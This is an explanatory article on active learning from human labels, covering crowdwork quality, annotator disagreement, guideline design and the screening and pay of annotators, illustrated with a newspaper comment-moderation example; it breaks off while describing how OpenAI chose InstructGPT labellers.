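# Active learning from human labels and the quality of crowdwork in model training

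## What is asked of people when a model learns from labels

Many machine-learning models learn from examples that people have labelled. A label is an answer attached to an example, such as "spam" or "not spam", a score from 0 to 100, or a choice between two pieces of text. The person who supplies the label is called an annotator. Labelling takes time, whereas unlabelled speech, text and images are often cheap and plentiful. Settles (2009) reports in *Active Learning Literature Survey* that labelling recorded speech word by word can take ten times as long as the recording, and labelling its individual sounds can take 400 times as long.

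Active learning is one response to that imbalance. The model helps choose which items people label next, so that it might reach the same accuracy with fewer labels. Another response is crowdwork, in which a buyer splits the labelling into small paid tasks and posts them on an online platform, where strangers of unknown skill and attention complete them. Projects can combine the two, but most active-learning methods assume a much more reliable annotator than a crowd provides.

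### The labelling loop

Suppose a newspaper wants software that flags hostile reader comments. It holds a million old comments and can pay for 5,000 labels. The million comments are its pool, the collection of unlabelled items from which it can choose questions. The work then goes in rounds:

1. Annotators label a small random sample, say 500 comments, and the newspaper trains a first classifier on their answers.
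2. The classifier gives every remaining comment a probability of being hostile. A formula called an acquisition function turns these outputs into a score for how useful a label would be. A simple one favours comments whose probability is close to one half.
3. The 200 or so top-scoring comments go to annotators, perhaps three to a comment.
4. Software combines the answers to each comment into a single label (this is aggregation) and adds the comment to the training set.
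5. The newspaper retrains the classifier and starts the next round, until the money runs out or accuracy stops rising.

Staff measure accuracy on a separate, randomly drawn set of comments with trusted answers. The comments chosen in step 2 are unsuitable because that step selects ones that are stranger and harder than average.

Choosing which comments to label could help a lot here because hostile comments are rare. If two in every hundred are hostile, 500 random comments contain about ten, and most of the labels go to comments that aren't hostile. But selection can also make results worse, so an active method has to beat a baseline that uses the same number of labels on randomly drawn items. In a small example from Settles, the task was to classify 2,000 online posts as being about baseball or hockey. After 30 labels, a classifier trained on the posts it was least sure of reached an accuracy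 of 0.810, against 0.730 for one trained on random posts. The gain is decent, but the problem was easy, and the dataset already included every label, so nobody had to read a post and decide how to label it.

### Judging an agent while it acts

People can also teach software by watching what it does. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes actions and learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, which somebody normally has to write as code. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER, a system that replaces the coded reward with a person who presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. The agent builds a model $\hat{H}(s,a)$ of how strongly the person would approve of action $a$ in situation $s$, then takes the action with the highest predicted approval.

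The awkward part is timing. In the Tetris experiment the agent placed less than one piece per second, so a trainer could respond to each placement. In Mountain Car, where a simulated car rocks between two hills to build up speed, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds. By the time a person has reacted, the action they meant is several steps in the past. Knox and Stone therefore divided each key press among recent actions, using a probability density $f$ for the delay in human reactions. An action that began $t_i$ seconds before the press and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it receives the credit

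$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx.$$

For Mountain Car, they assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. So if the press comes just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

Nine people trained Tetris agents using TAMER, and the agents cleared 66 lines per game on average by the third game. The other learning methods in the comparison had cleared five lines or fewer by then. The best of them went on to clear hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games, so the advantage of human training was faster learning at the start. TAMER learns nothing when the trainer presses no key, since the trainer may be content or may have stopped looking.

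A key press has no natural size, though. Is "that's right" worth 1 point or 100? In 2013 Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, avoided the conversion with a method called Advise, which reads "right" and "wrong" as labels on the action itself. Advise has a parameter $C$, the probability that a piece of feedback is correct. If an action has collected $\Delta$ more "rights" than "wrongs", the probability that it is the best one is

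$$\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta}+(1-C)^{\Delta}},$$

before taking into account the feedback on other actions. Two net "rights" from a teacher with $C = 0.8$ give 0.94; from a teacher with $C = 0.55$ they give only 0.60. The agent multiplies the resulting preferences by what it has worked out from its own experience.

These experiments used a simulated teacher. On the scoring scale, 0 is the unaided learner and 1 is the maximum. When the teacher commented on every action and was always right, Advise scored 0.77 in a tiny version of Pac-Man and the best rival scored 0.58. When the teacher commented on half the actions and was right 80% of the time, Advise fell behind that rival in Pac-Man (0.13 against 0.25) but stayed ahead in a second game, Frogger (0.22 against 0.09).

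Advise requires $C$ in advance and handles only one teacher. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) removes both limits and adds active learning. After an episode, the agent estimates how uncertain it is whether each action was the best available, and requests feedback only on the most uncertain ones. Several trainers answer, and the software estimates each trainer's reliability from the pattern of their answers as they come in.

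In Pac-Man, feedback on randomly chosen actions raised the area under the learning curve (a measure of how fast the agent improves) from 547 to 632, and feedback on the uncertain actions raised it to 661. In a taxi-driving game with many good routes, choosing the actions this way made almost no difference (209.8, against 209.2 for random). The choice mattered more where success depended on a few narrow passages, and in a simulator of type 1 diabetes where the agent doses insulin. One virtual adult in the simulator spent 61% of training with blood glucose in the target range without feedback, 80% with random feedback and 89% with chosen feedback. In both Pac-Man and the diabetes task, most of the improvement came from having any feedback at all, and choosing it well added a smaller amount.

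The four trainers were again simulated, with preset chances of 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of being right. Erskine and colleagues show that their software can estimate these chances. This works better than assuming a wrong value and slightly worse than knowing the right one. Real people get tired, and they misread the same instruction in the same way, but these experiments don't test either effect.

In another line of work, people compare two trajectories, or stretches of behaviour, and say which is better. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces this approach to two groups who proposed it independently in 2011. In the now common version, a reward model learns from many such comparisons to score behaviour, and the agent then learns from those scores. People don't have to react within half a second or put a number on their approval. The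 credit problem moves to the reward model, which has to infer which moments made the preferred trajectory better.

### When the items are separate

Most of this is unnecessary for the hostile comments, because an annotator's label on one comment doesn't affect what the next comment says. Each label applies only to the text on the screen, so there is no need to assign credit across time steps.

A reinforcement learner has to try actions whose results it can't predict, and Settles likens this to an active learner requesting labels for items it can't classify. But with each experiment, the reinforcement learner gives up the reward it could have had from a safe action. The labelling loop has no such trade-off. A question takes the annotator's time and is worth only what the answer teaches the model. But if the newspaper also deletes the comments that annotators mark as hostile, the label has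 some value of its own. Each answer changes the classifier, and therefore the next choice of questions, but it doesn't change the comments themselves.

This independence is a large part of why labelling suits crowds. The newspaper can send out 200 comments at once, in any order, to people who never meet, and it can ask a second and a third person about a comment whose label is in doubt. None of this is possible when a TAMER trainer is watching a live game.

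Comparing two chatbot answers to the same prompt falls between these settings. It is a comparison of one-step trajectories, where the prompt is the situation, the answer is the action, and the next prompt is unrelated. The nearest standard model is the contextual bandit. *Interactive Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2023) defines it as a series of rounds in which the learner sees a context, picks an action and observes the reward for that action alone. In a preference comparison, the person instead says which of two actions is better, without giving either a number.

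As with comments, each comparison stands alone, and the verdict applies to the whole answer. But as in Tetris, the annotator is judging the model's own behaviour. The comparisons train a reward model, which changes the chatbot, so the next annotators see different answers. Choosing which pairs to show them is therefore a different problem from choosing which comments to label. In longer conversations, the answers also form a sequence, as moves do in Tetris, because an early answer affects what the user types next.

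### The annotator in the textbook

The active-learning literature often calls the source of labels an "oracle". In the textbook version, the oracle is a single annotator who is always right, always answers, and costs the same every time.

The most important thing asked of annotators is that they always be right. Zhu gives the standard illustration of what active learning can achieve. Suppose hostility depended on a single number, with every comment above some cut-off hostile and every comment below it fine. Locating the cut-off to within an error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ random labels. An active learner can ask about the middle comment, discard half the range and repeat, which takes about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ labels. For an error of 1%, that is roughly seven labels instead of 100. But if the annotator gets the first question wrong, the search discards the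 half that contains the cut-off, and no later answer can bring it back. Methods built for noisy labels guard against this by asking more questions, but Zhu notes a classical result that active learning has no advantage over random labelling when labels are noisy enough. Comments that confuse the classifier also often confuse people, so active learning tends to send annotators the questions they are most likely to get wrong.

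Crowdworkers also come and go. For *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) collected 300 ratings of word similarity in under 11 minutes, while 8,000 judgements on whether one sentence follows from another took 89 hours. Workers did as much or as little as they liked, and a small number of them typically did a large portion of a task. An active learning loop that needs one batch of labels before choosing the next therefore depends on when workers finish. A worker may also leave just as the loop has collected enough of their labels to show that they are reliable.

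The time it takes to label an item also varies between items and between annotators. In experiments that timed annotators, Settles and his colleagues found that active learning methods that ignore these differences may do no better than random selection. A method that halves the number of labels saves no time if the items it picks take twice as long to label.

### From invented questions to Mechanical Turk

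Early active learning soon produced questions that human annotators could not answer. In the version that Dana Angluin formalised in 1988, the learner could make up any question. Settles recounts that Baum and Lang tried this with people in 1992, to train a neural network to read handwriting. Many of the images the learner generated were unrecognisable blends of several characters, so there was no sensible label to give. Work published in 1994 used only real items. Cohn and colleagues drew them one at a time and decided for each whether to request a label. Lewis and Gale ranked a whole pool of texts and picked from the top, which is the method the newspaper uses.

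Amazon's Mechanical Turk made very large labelling projects possible. A buyer posts a batch of short forms, sets a price and says how many different accounts should answer each form. Workers pick the tasks they want, and the buyer can require a qualifying test, refuse payment or add a bonus. According to Zhu, ImageNet, a collection of about 15 million labelled images, drew on 48,940 Mechanical Turk annotators in 167 countries over more than two years.

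Snow and colleagues tested the quality of crowdworkers' labels on five language tasks that already had expert labels. They collected ten answers per item, 21,690 labels in all, for $25.82. In the most detailed comparison, workers rated 100 news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were overall. A single worker agreed with the experts less well than another expert did (an average correlation of 0.42 across the emotions, against 0.58). Averaging four workers' ratings matched an expert's level of agreement, though the number needed varied by emotion. Two workers were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, while surprise took nine, and for fear even ten fell short of one expert.

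They also trained a simple emotion-scoring program on each kind of label. On five of the seven scales, a program trained on one set of worker labels did better than one trained on a single expert's labels. They suggest this is because a set of worker labels comes from several people, which dilutes any one person's bias. The programs performed poorly, with correlations mostly below 0.2, and learned from only 100 headlines, so this result is weaker evidence than the agreement figures. Weighting each worker's vote by their record on items with trusted answers added about four percentage points of accuracy on the sentence task and about three on a task of putting events in order.

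All of these figures depend on the expert labels being correct. In the task on the meanings of the word "president", the pooled workers disagreed with the experts on one example out of 177, a sentence about the Egyptian president visiting Libya. The experts had labeled him the head of a company, while nine of the ten workers correctly chose another meaning.

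## Defining the label and deciding whether there is one right answer

The question about the Egyptian president had a right answer, which the experts missed, but the newspaper can't be sure there is a right answer to whether "Typical, coming from a teacher" is a hostile comment. Before anyone can mark an annotator right or wrong, the newspaper has to define "hostile" and decide whether annotators should apply its standard or give their own view.

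Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, treat annotation as a measurement problem and borrow four stages from social science. A team first defines the concept, then turns the definition into an instrument made up of a question, a set of allowed answers and guidelines. Annotators apply the instrument to the items. Finally, the team checks whether repeating the process would give the same labels (reliability) and whether the labels correctly measure the concept (validity).

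Most teams check quality mainly by measuring whether annotators agree, which is evidence of reliability, not validity. Ten annotators who all equate swearing with hostility will agree closely, but they will all mislabel politely worded threats and friendly comments that contain swearing. Sometimes a team sacrifices validity to raise agreement. One researcher interviewed for the paper had coded trial transcripts for gender stereotypes, and the team raised agreement by coding whole exchanges instead of single sentences. A sexualised claim that a lawyer made three times in an exchange then counted only once, although the interviewee believed that repetition affects listeners.

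The framework is based on a review of 132 publications and ten hour-long interviews from late 2025. All ten interviewees were researchers in North America, and seven had worked on five projects or fewer. They had all annotated data themselves, but the interviews are a poor guide to how a task looks to someone who annotates for a living. Harvey and colleagues chose people for the variety of their experience and say the sample isn't representative. The interviews can show that a kind of problem exists but not how common it is.

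### Five sources of trouble

Harvey and colleagues sort annotation problems by where they come from. The examples here apply their five sources to the newspaper's comments.

| Source | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Error: the annotator didn't follow the instructions | A tired annotator marks every comment with a swear word as hostile | Give feedback, retrain, or remove the annotator's labels |
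| Ambiguity: the instructions leave the answer open | A reader quotes an insult in order to condemn it, and the guidelines don't mention quotations | Add a rule for quotations, or a new category |
| Impossibility: the item lacks the necessary information | "You would say that" appears without the comment it replies to | Show the earlier comment, or drop the item |
| Subjectivity: the answer depends on values or assumptions | Two careful readers differ on whether a joke about vegans is demeaning | Write a rule that covers such jokes |
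| Identity: the wrong kind of annotator answered | A language model answers a survey of what local readers find hurtful | Remove those labels and ask the intended people |

A team can create some of these problems itself. Another interviewee wanted crowdworkers to judge the clarity of websites' terms of service. Removing the web formatting would have made the text easier to read, but would also have removed the bold type and font sizes that affect how clear the terms are. Questions that sound factual can also be subjective, such as what skin tone a person in a photograph has.

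The usual remedy is to collect more answers and take the majority. This works for errors if annotators make them independently. But if the guidelines don't mention quotations, a majority vote only shows what most annotators think the newspaper meant. For the reply without its context, it gives the most common guess. For the vegan joke, it gives the majority's opinion, which may not be what the newspaper wanted. Collecting a hundred more answers from a language model also wouldn't add any from local readers.

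Blaming the annotators can be worse. Zhang and colleagues (2025), cited by Harvey and colleagues, found that managers often treated all low-agreement labels as errors and refused to pay large numbers of workers. Widespread disagreement more likely means that the question is ambiguous or the items are impossible to label. In that case, the workers lose their pay and the next group's labels are no better.

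Two checks help to separate the sources. An option such as "cannot tell from what is shown" separates impossible items from ambiguous instructions. Asking the same person again some weeks later helps to separate opinion from carelessness, since someone with a settled view will usually repeat it. But a person who has consistently misread the question will repeat their answer too, and nobody has established how long to wait. Asking again is also very rare. According to Harvey and colleagues, only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main computational linguistics archive report it.

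### One standard or many views

Better instructions can settle the label for the vegan joke only by telling at least one of the two readers to set their own view aside. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) argues that a project should decide openly whether it wants to do this. A project with prescriptive guidelines sets one standard and asks annotators to apply it. A project with descriptive guidelines asks annotators for their own views, so the dataset works like a detailed survey.

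They tested the difference on 200 Twitter posts, using three groups of 20 Mechanical Turk workers. The descriptive group answered whether they personally felt that each post was hateful. The prescriptive group answered whether it met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines. The control group got the prescriptive question and a one-sentence definition of hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group, or people because they belong to one.

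Average agreement was 74% in the descriptive group, 94% in the prescriptive group and 73% in the control group. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.20, 0.78 and 0.15 respectively. So the short definition made no visible difference to agreement. The control group also didn't differ systematically from the descriptive group in which posts its members disagreed about. A team that writes a one-sentence definition and hopes for consistent labels is probably collecting personal opinions without realising it.

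The size of the gap is less certain. Röttger and colleagues used only posts on which three earlier annotators had split two to one, and they recruited equal numbers of men and women, hoping for more disagreement. On ordinary posts, agreement would probably be higher within all three groups. A kappa of 0.78 shows that people applied the same rule, but the rule could still be a bad one.

Prescriptive guidelines make quality control easier, because every disagreement points to either a misapplied rule or a gap in the rules. They also give outsiders a written standard to object to. But they are hard to write and slow to learn (guidelines for Facebook's moderators that leaked in 2021 ran to 300 pages), and some cases will always fall outside them. A descriptive prompt takes a minute to write, but representing a population's views on an item takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators. One project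 collected toxicity ratings from 641 people, but for just 15 texts. It's also hard to tell a mistake from an unusual opinion when no answer is officially wrong.

The choice between prescriptive and descriptive labeling depends on what the labels are for. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) recommends prescriptive guidelines for a content moderation system. For a descriptive dataset, it suggests a looser definition of hate with fewer criteria.

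### Whether disagreement is information

In 2022 Barbara Plank introduced the term "human label variation" for disagreement that reflects real differences of judgement rather than mistakes. Researchers who want to preserve this variation argue that a majority vote on a question of judgement returns the view of whichever group supplied the most annotators. Röttger and colleagues note that annotators who aren't Black are more likely to rate African American English as toxic. If these annotators make up most of the workforce, their judgement becomes the label, and a model trained on it treats the dialect itself as a sign of toxicity.

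*Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (Sirotkina, 2026) makes the same argument about political images. Sirotkina trained a classifier on about 82,000 ratings by 5,575 US adults to predict which groups will see an image more favourably. In an existing set of protest photographs, images with higher scores for perceived violence tended to be those that the classifier predicted Republicans and conservatives would view more favourably. This correlation between scores and predictions doesn't prove that the original annotators were biased, but it makes it risky to treat the violence score as a plain fact about the photograph.

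The case for a single label starts from the newspaper's choice to delete a comment or leave it up. Two people who post the same insult can fairly expect the same treatment, whoever reviews it. A model that enforces a policy needs examples of that policy being applied, and a record of how annotators felt is a poor substitute.

Defenders of human label variation can reply that a single decision doesn't require a single label in the data. The newspaper could record what share of annotators found each comment hostile and delete those above, say, 70%. It could then send a comment that split people 55 to 45 to an editor, whereas a majority vote would have given it the same label as one that everybody condemned. Opponents answer that this turns the rules into an opinion poll. The result changes with the choice of annotators, an unpopular minority gets less protection, and a commenter can't look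 up what 70% means. But the written policy also reflects somebody's opinion. Röttger and colleagues accept that guideline writers who don't involve marginalised people may disregard minority views.

*Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (2026), a paper on personalised content moderation, goes further and treats every hate speech label as a valid expression of one person's perspective. That makes sense if each reader has their own filter, but it leaves no grounds for discarding a label from someone who misread the text or clicked the wrong button.

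Much of this dispute goes away once it is clear what the labels will be used for. Sirotkina recommends single labels for factual questions, such as whether a bill passed, and distributions for questions of tone or sentiment, but warns that the boundary is a continuum and that many items involve both kinds of disagreement. The newspaper has good reason to choose a written standard for deletions. A smaller descriptive survey of its readers would still help it write that standard, because otherwise the editors are guessing at what readers find hostile.

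### Keeping the disagreement in the label

A team that wants to preserve variation can use a soft label, which records the distribution of answers. If six of ten annotators call a comment hostile, the hard label is "hostile" and the soft label is 0.6 hostile, 0.4 not. Training needs little change. The standard loss is

$$L = -\sum_c q_c \log p_c,$$

where $q_c$ is the label's share for category $c$ and $p_c$ is the model's probability. With the hard label, the loss keeps falling as the model's probability of "hostile" approaches 1. With the soft label, it is lowest when that probability is 0.6.

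A soft label from three annotators is crude, however. If readers are evenly divided about a comment, three of them will be unanimous a quarter of the time. In *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) therefore describe a third kind of label, a probability distribution over the share of readers who would give each answer. Eight "hostile" answers out of ten and 80 out of 100 give the same soft label of 0.8, but a distributional label could be much narrower in the second case.

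A model trained on everyone's answers may still fail to represent some of them. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested how well 15 algorithms predicted each annotator's ratings of texts in 46 English datasets. Most of the algorithms were designed to model individuals, and the rest were simple averages. The more often other people gave a different answer from an annotator on the same text, the worse the predictions for that annotator were.

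Too little data doesn't seem to explain the effect, since annotators who had supplied fewer labels did not get significantly worse predictions. Carelessness may explain part of it, because someone who clicks at random also disagrees with others and is impossible to predict, and the disagreement score doesn't separate careless annotators from those with unusual views. Even so, people with unusual views can't assume that a model trained on their labels has learned those views.

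### What disagreement does to active learning

A common acquisition function is entropy. If the model gives a comment probability $p$ of being hostile, its entropy is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The score is 0 when the model is certain and peaks at 1 when $p = 0.5$. Suppose readers really are evenly split on the vegan joke. A model that has learned everything about the joke will predict 0.5, so the joke will get the highest possible score. The newspaper pays for three labels, which settle nothing, and similar jokes are at the top of the list in the next round.

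van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, saw something like this in simulations on existing datasets, where the software bought one annotator's label at a time. On tweets labelled for moral content, choosing the most uncertain items made the model worse at predicting individual annotators early in training. The software kept buying more labels for tweets it had already included, to reduce their entropy, but the few available annotators simply disagreed. A dataset of hate speech ratings showed a similar pattern.

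Gruber and colleagues trace the problem to the textbook picture of the annotator, and to the assumption behind it that each item has one true label to supply. They propose four changes to the loop:

1. Train and evaluate the model on distributions, using measures of how far its predicted distribution is from the annotators'.
2. Choose items with an acquisition function that allows for human disagreement and can request several labels for the same item.
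3. Choose who answers as well as what to ask. This includes whether to ask a person or a language model, and how many of them.
4. Try to separate real variation from mistakes, and don't assume that all disagreement is one or the other.

For the second change, they point to a method that Baumler and colleagues published in 2023. It trains a separate model to predict how much annotators will disagree about each item, then selects the items where this predicted human entropy differs most from the main model's entropy. Suppose the main model gives 0.5 to both the vegan joke and a comment in unfamiliar slang. If the second model predicts that people will split evenly over the joke, the two entropies match and the newspaper doesn't need to have it labeled. If it predicts a 95 to 5 split on the slang, the human entropy is only 0.29 while the main model's is 1, so that comment is a better candidate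 for labeling. The method can also find comments where the main model is confident but people disagree, which ordinary uncertainty sampling would skip.

The disagreement model needs training data in which several people have labelled each item, so the newspaper has to spend money before it can save any. Entropy also doesn't show which label is favoured. If the model is 95% sure that a comment is hostile and 95% of people think it's fine, the two entropies are equal and the method doesn't detect the mismatch.

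The third change has had more testing. *ACTOR* (Wang and Plank, 2023) gives each annotator a separate output in the model, so the loop can choose an item and an annotator together. Van der Meer and colleagues choose an annotator for each selected item, for instance the one whose past items are least like it. On 990 chatbot conversations with about 73 safety judgements each, their best method used 38% fewer labels than training on the full dataset and matched the distribution of judgements slightly better. But choosing annotators at random used 37% fewer labels and matched the distribution almost as well, so most of the reduction came from not collecting all 73 judgements. On two datasets with only three or four labels per item, choosing annotators had no clear advantage over ordinary active learning.

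Seeking out dissenters can also make people look more divided than they are. One strategy, which picked the annotator least similar to the others, improved predictions for the tenth of annotators whom the model served worst. But by the end of training, only 17% of its items had roughly the right amount of disagreement, compared with 64% when annotators were chosen at random.

Nobody has a good general method for the fourth change. Gruber and colleagues note that researchers often reason in a circle, inferring from disagreement that a task is subjective and then using its subjectivity to explain the disagreement. Their overall proposal is conceptual, and they say that parts of it don't yet exist in working systems. For now, the easiest protection is to remove avoidable disagreement before the active learning loop starts.

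### Piloting a guideline

Suppose the newspaper's first draft asks, "Is this comment hostile?" Annotators will have to guess whether that covers rudeness to politicians, attacks on ideas and slurs. The newspaper could replace it with two narrower questions:

- Does the comment insult, threaten or demean a person or a group of people?
- If so, does it target them because of a protected characteristic, such as sex, race or religion?

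The answer to the first question is no for "Your pension plan is idiotic." For "The minister is an idiot," the answers are yes and then no, and for "Women are too stupid to vote," both are yes. The editors can then decide to delete the third comment and tolerate the second, rather than leaving that decision to each annotator.

These are the same two parts as in the definition that Röttger and colleagues gave their control group, whose members answered with a single yes or no and agreed very little. Their experiment didn't test separate questions, so splitting the question may not raise agreement much either. But it does show which part people disagree about, and that makes the guideline easier to fix. A pilot could then run like this:

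1. Write down what the labels are for, whose judgement they should reflect, and whether the guideline is prescriptive or descriptive.
2. Fix what annotators will see. Here that means one comment, the comment it replies to and the headline.
3. Draft the questions with a "cannot tell" option and a few worked examples. Have somebody who knows the policy well check that the draft is clear and matches it.
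4. Draw about 100 comments at random and add 50 that look difficult. Keep the two sets apart, because agreement on the difficult ones will understate agreement overall.
5. Have five or more people from the intended group of annotators answer independently, with a short reason for each answer. Give them 20 of the same comments again two weeks later.
6. Read the disagreements and assign each to one of the five sources. Retrain people for errors, and rewrite the guideline for ambiguity. If many answers are "cannot tell", show more context.
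7. Test the revised version on fresh comments. People who have discussed the old ones already know the answers.
8. Stop when new disagreements no longer reveal gaps in the guideline. Then fix the wording before active learning begins, since labels collected under an old rule will teach the model the old rule.

The numbers are only a reasonable starting point. In step 6, if the project is descriptive, the newspaper should fix misunderstandings but leave differences of opinion alone, even if agreement stays low.

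Answers to narrow questions may not show whether people think a comment breaks the rule. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that people label the same object differently when asked about facts than when asked whether it breaks a rule based on those facts. Training a model on the factual answers and then using it to judge violations introduced a notable error. The newspaper's first question is close to a factual one, and an annotator might agree that a comment insults someone but not think it should be deleted. So the pilot should also ask another group to read the policy and answer, "Does this comment break the rule?" If their answers differ much from what the two narrow questions imply, the newspaper should train its model on the rule question and use the narrow ones to find out why people disagree.

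## Recruiting, testing and paying annotators

With its guideline fixed, the newspaper needs people to apply it. It has four main places to look.

| Source | How it works | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open platform, such as Mechanical Turk | Anyone who meets the buyer's filters can take the task | Short questions in large volumes, surveys of opinion | The buyer knows little about the workers, and they can leave at any time |
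| Managed vendor, such as Scale AI | A contractor recruits, trains and supervises workers | Long projects with detailed rules | The buyer may not see how the vendor trains or pays people |
| In-house team | Employees do the labelling | Confidential data, guidelines that still change, gold items (items with a trusted answer) | Few people, who tend to share assumptions |
| Paid experts | Professionals work by the hour, usually through a broker | Questions that a layperson can't judge | High cost, and few people who can check the answers |

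Many projects use more than one kind of annotator. For *RiskCueBench* (Luo, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of 1,648 videos for testing whether models can foresee accidents and violence, three researchers wrote the guidelines and labelled the first 60 videos, and Mechanical Turk workers then did the large-scale labelling. Similarly, the newspaper's editors could write the gold items, and a vendor or a screened group of platform workers could label the rest. Hiring a lawyer makes sense only if the task is to judge whether a comment is libellous.

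### The move towards experts

AI developers once relied mainly on generalists, who wrote examples of helpful chatbot responses and scored chatbots' answers. According to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), the industry came to worry that chatbots trained on such scores sounded clever but were still too unreliable to be useful. Programming was an exception, because software can check whether code runs. Financial analysis can't be checked this way, so developers have paid professionals billions of dollars to write detailed criteria for good work in their fields.

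One worker, whom ifeng calls Katya, joined several hundred people on a project of this kind. They wrote questions that a user might ask, then an ideal answer to each, then a checklist of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours. A developer can use one checklist to grade any number of model answers, so an hour of expert time yields more feedback than it would if the expert only picked the better of two answers. But a bad criterion does more damage than a bad choice, because it affects every answer graded with that checklist.

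The advertised rates are high. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), a report by the news agency AFP, found listings at $30 to $50 an hour for experts in subjects such as biology. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reported rates of $150 an hour and higher, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering attorneys $400. These rates are for different jobs, and advertised rates aren't annual earnings, so the figures don't show how fast pay has risen. Mercor, the broker that hired Katya, says about 30,000 professionals work through it each week.

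Developers rarely publish how much of each kind of labour they buy, so it's hard to say how far the mix has shifted. Generalist work hasn't disappeared. After Katya's first project ended, Mercor offered her work rating chatbot conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September for two of its Claude models, still lists choosing between answers among the jobs the company buys through data work platforms.

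### Screening in four steps

Buyers usually check in stages, starting with the cheapest, whether someone can apply the newspaper's guideline, because a law degree or a long record on a platform doesn't show that they can.

On Mechanical Turk, a buyer can first use **platform filters** to limit a task to workers in certain countries who have completed a minimum number of tasks and had a minimum share of them approved. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022) required 5,000 completed tasks and 98% approval. These filters are free, but a high approval rate only shows that earlier buyers accepted a worker's answers to other questions. The filters also exclude all newcomers, including careful ones.

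**A qualification test** uses the actual task or something close to it. In the same project, 400 workers read five short passages and answered two multiple-choice questions on each. The test took eight to ten minutes and paid $2, plus $1 for passing. 249 workers met the 90% threshold, and 194 of them completed the main task. The test payments totaled $1,049, or about $5.40 for each worker who completed the main task, before any platform fees.

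**A training round** lets annotators learn from their mistakes. For *POQue* (2022), a dataset about the outcomes of events in stories, researchers read each worker's first 10 to 30 annotations, sent feedback and paid a bonus for the time this took. They removed the work of 26 people. Ten had obviously worked in bad faith. The other 16, whom a filter for bad faith alone would have missed, seemed to be trying but still didn't follow the instructions after repeated feedback. The researchers paid everyone who had worked in good faith, including those whose answers they discarded.

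Good teaching materials may matter more than testing. *DialCrowd 2.0* (2022), which describes a toolkit for crowdsourced dialogue tasks, cites a 2016 study in which well-chosen examples with explanations improved data quality more than gold questions did.

**A pilot** then has the selected workers annotate real items under normal conditions. It tests the workers and the pay, unlike the pilot in the previous section, which tested the guideline. For *I'm Not Mad* (2021), a project on how negation changes what a sentence implies, researchers read tens of thousands of pilot responses and qualified 834 workers. They also timed the tasks and reset the pay so that about 75% of the pilot tasks would have paid more than $15 an hour. They repeated this calculation during the study. They also kept sampling answers, because a worker who passes every stage may still get careless later.

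### How much a short test can tell

Suppose the newspaper tests applicants on ten gold comments and accepts anyone who gets at least eight right. If a worker answers each item correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of passing a test of $n$ items with a pass mark of $k$ is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i}.$$

Suppose a test has ten questions and workers need at least eight right answers to pass. A worker who is right 60% of the time has a 12.1% chance of getting exactly eight right, a 4.0% chance of getting nine and a 0.6% chance of getting all ten, so about 17% of such workers pass. About 7% of workers who are right 90% of the time fail.

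| Test | Workers right 60% of the time who pass | Workers right 90% of the time who fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 items, pass mark 8 | 16.7% | 7.0% |
| 10 items, pass mark 9 | 4.6% | 26.4% |
| 20 items, pass mark 16 | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| 50 items, pass mark 40 | 0.2% | 0.9% |

Raising the pass mark to nine keeps out most weak workers but also rejects a quarter of the good ones. A longer test lets in fewer weak workers and rejects fewer good ones.

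The value of a longer test depends on who applies. If four in five applicants answer correctly only 60% of the time and the rest do so 90% of the time, the weaker group makes up 42% of those who pass the ten-item test. Its share falls to 18% with 20 items and to about 1% with 50.

At 30 seconds a comment and $15 an hour, a ten-item test costs $1.25 per applicant and a 50-item test costs $6.25. The longer test also requires the editors to agree on the answers to 50 comments. A sensible compromise is to give everyone ten items and give the other 40 only to those who do reasonably well. Even 50 items do little to distinguish between workers close to the pass mark; for example, a worker who is right 80% of the time passes 58% of the time. That matters less, since accepting or rejecting such a worker is a close call anyway.

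The choice of gold items can matter more than the number. If only two comments in a hundred are hostile, someone who marks everything "not hostile" will average 98% on a randomly drawn test. The newspaper should include plenty of hostile comments in the test and set a separate pass mark for each category. The formula assumes that people work as carefully on the job as they do on the test, which is optimistic.

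### How OpenAI chose labellers for InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) is unusually open about how a developer picked its annotators. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and through Scale AI. They wrote model answers and ranked outputs, and OpenAI used their work to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Candidates went through four checks:

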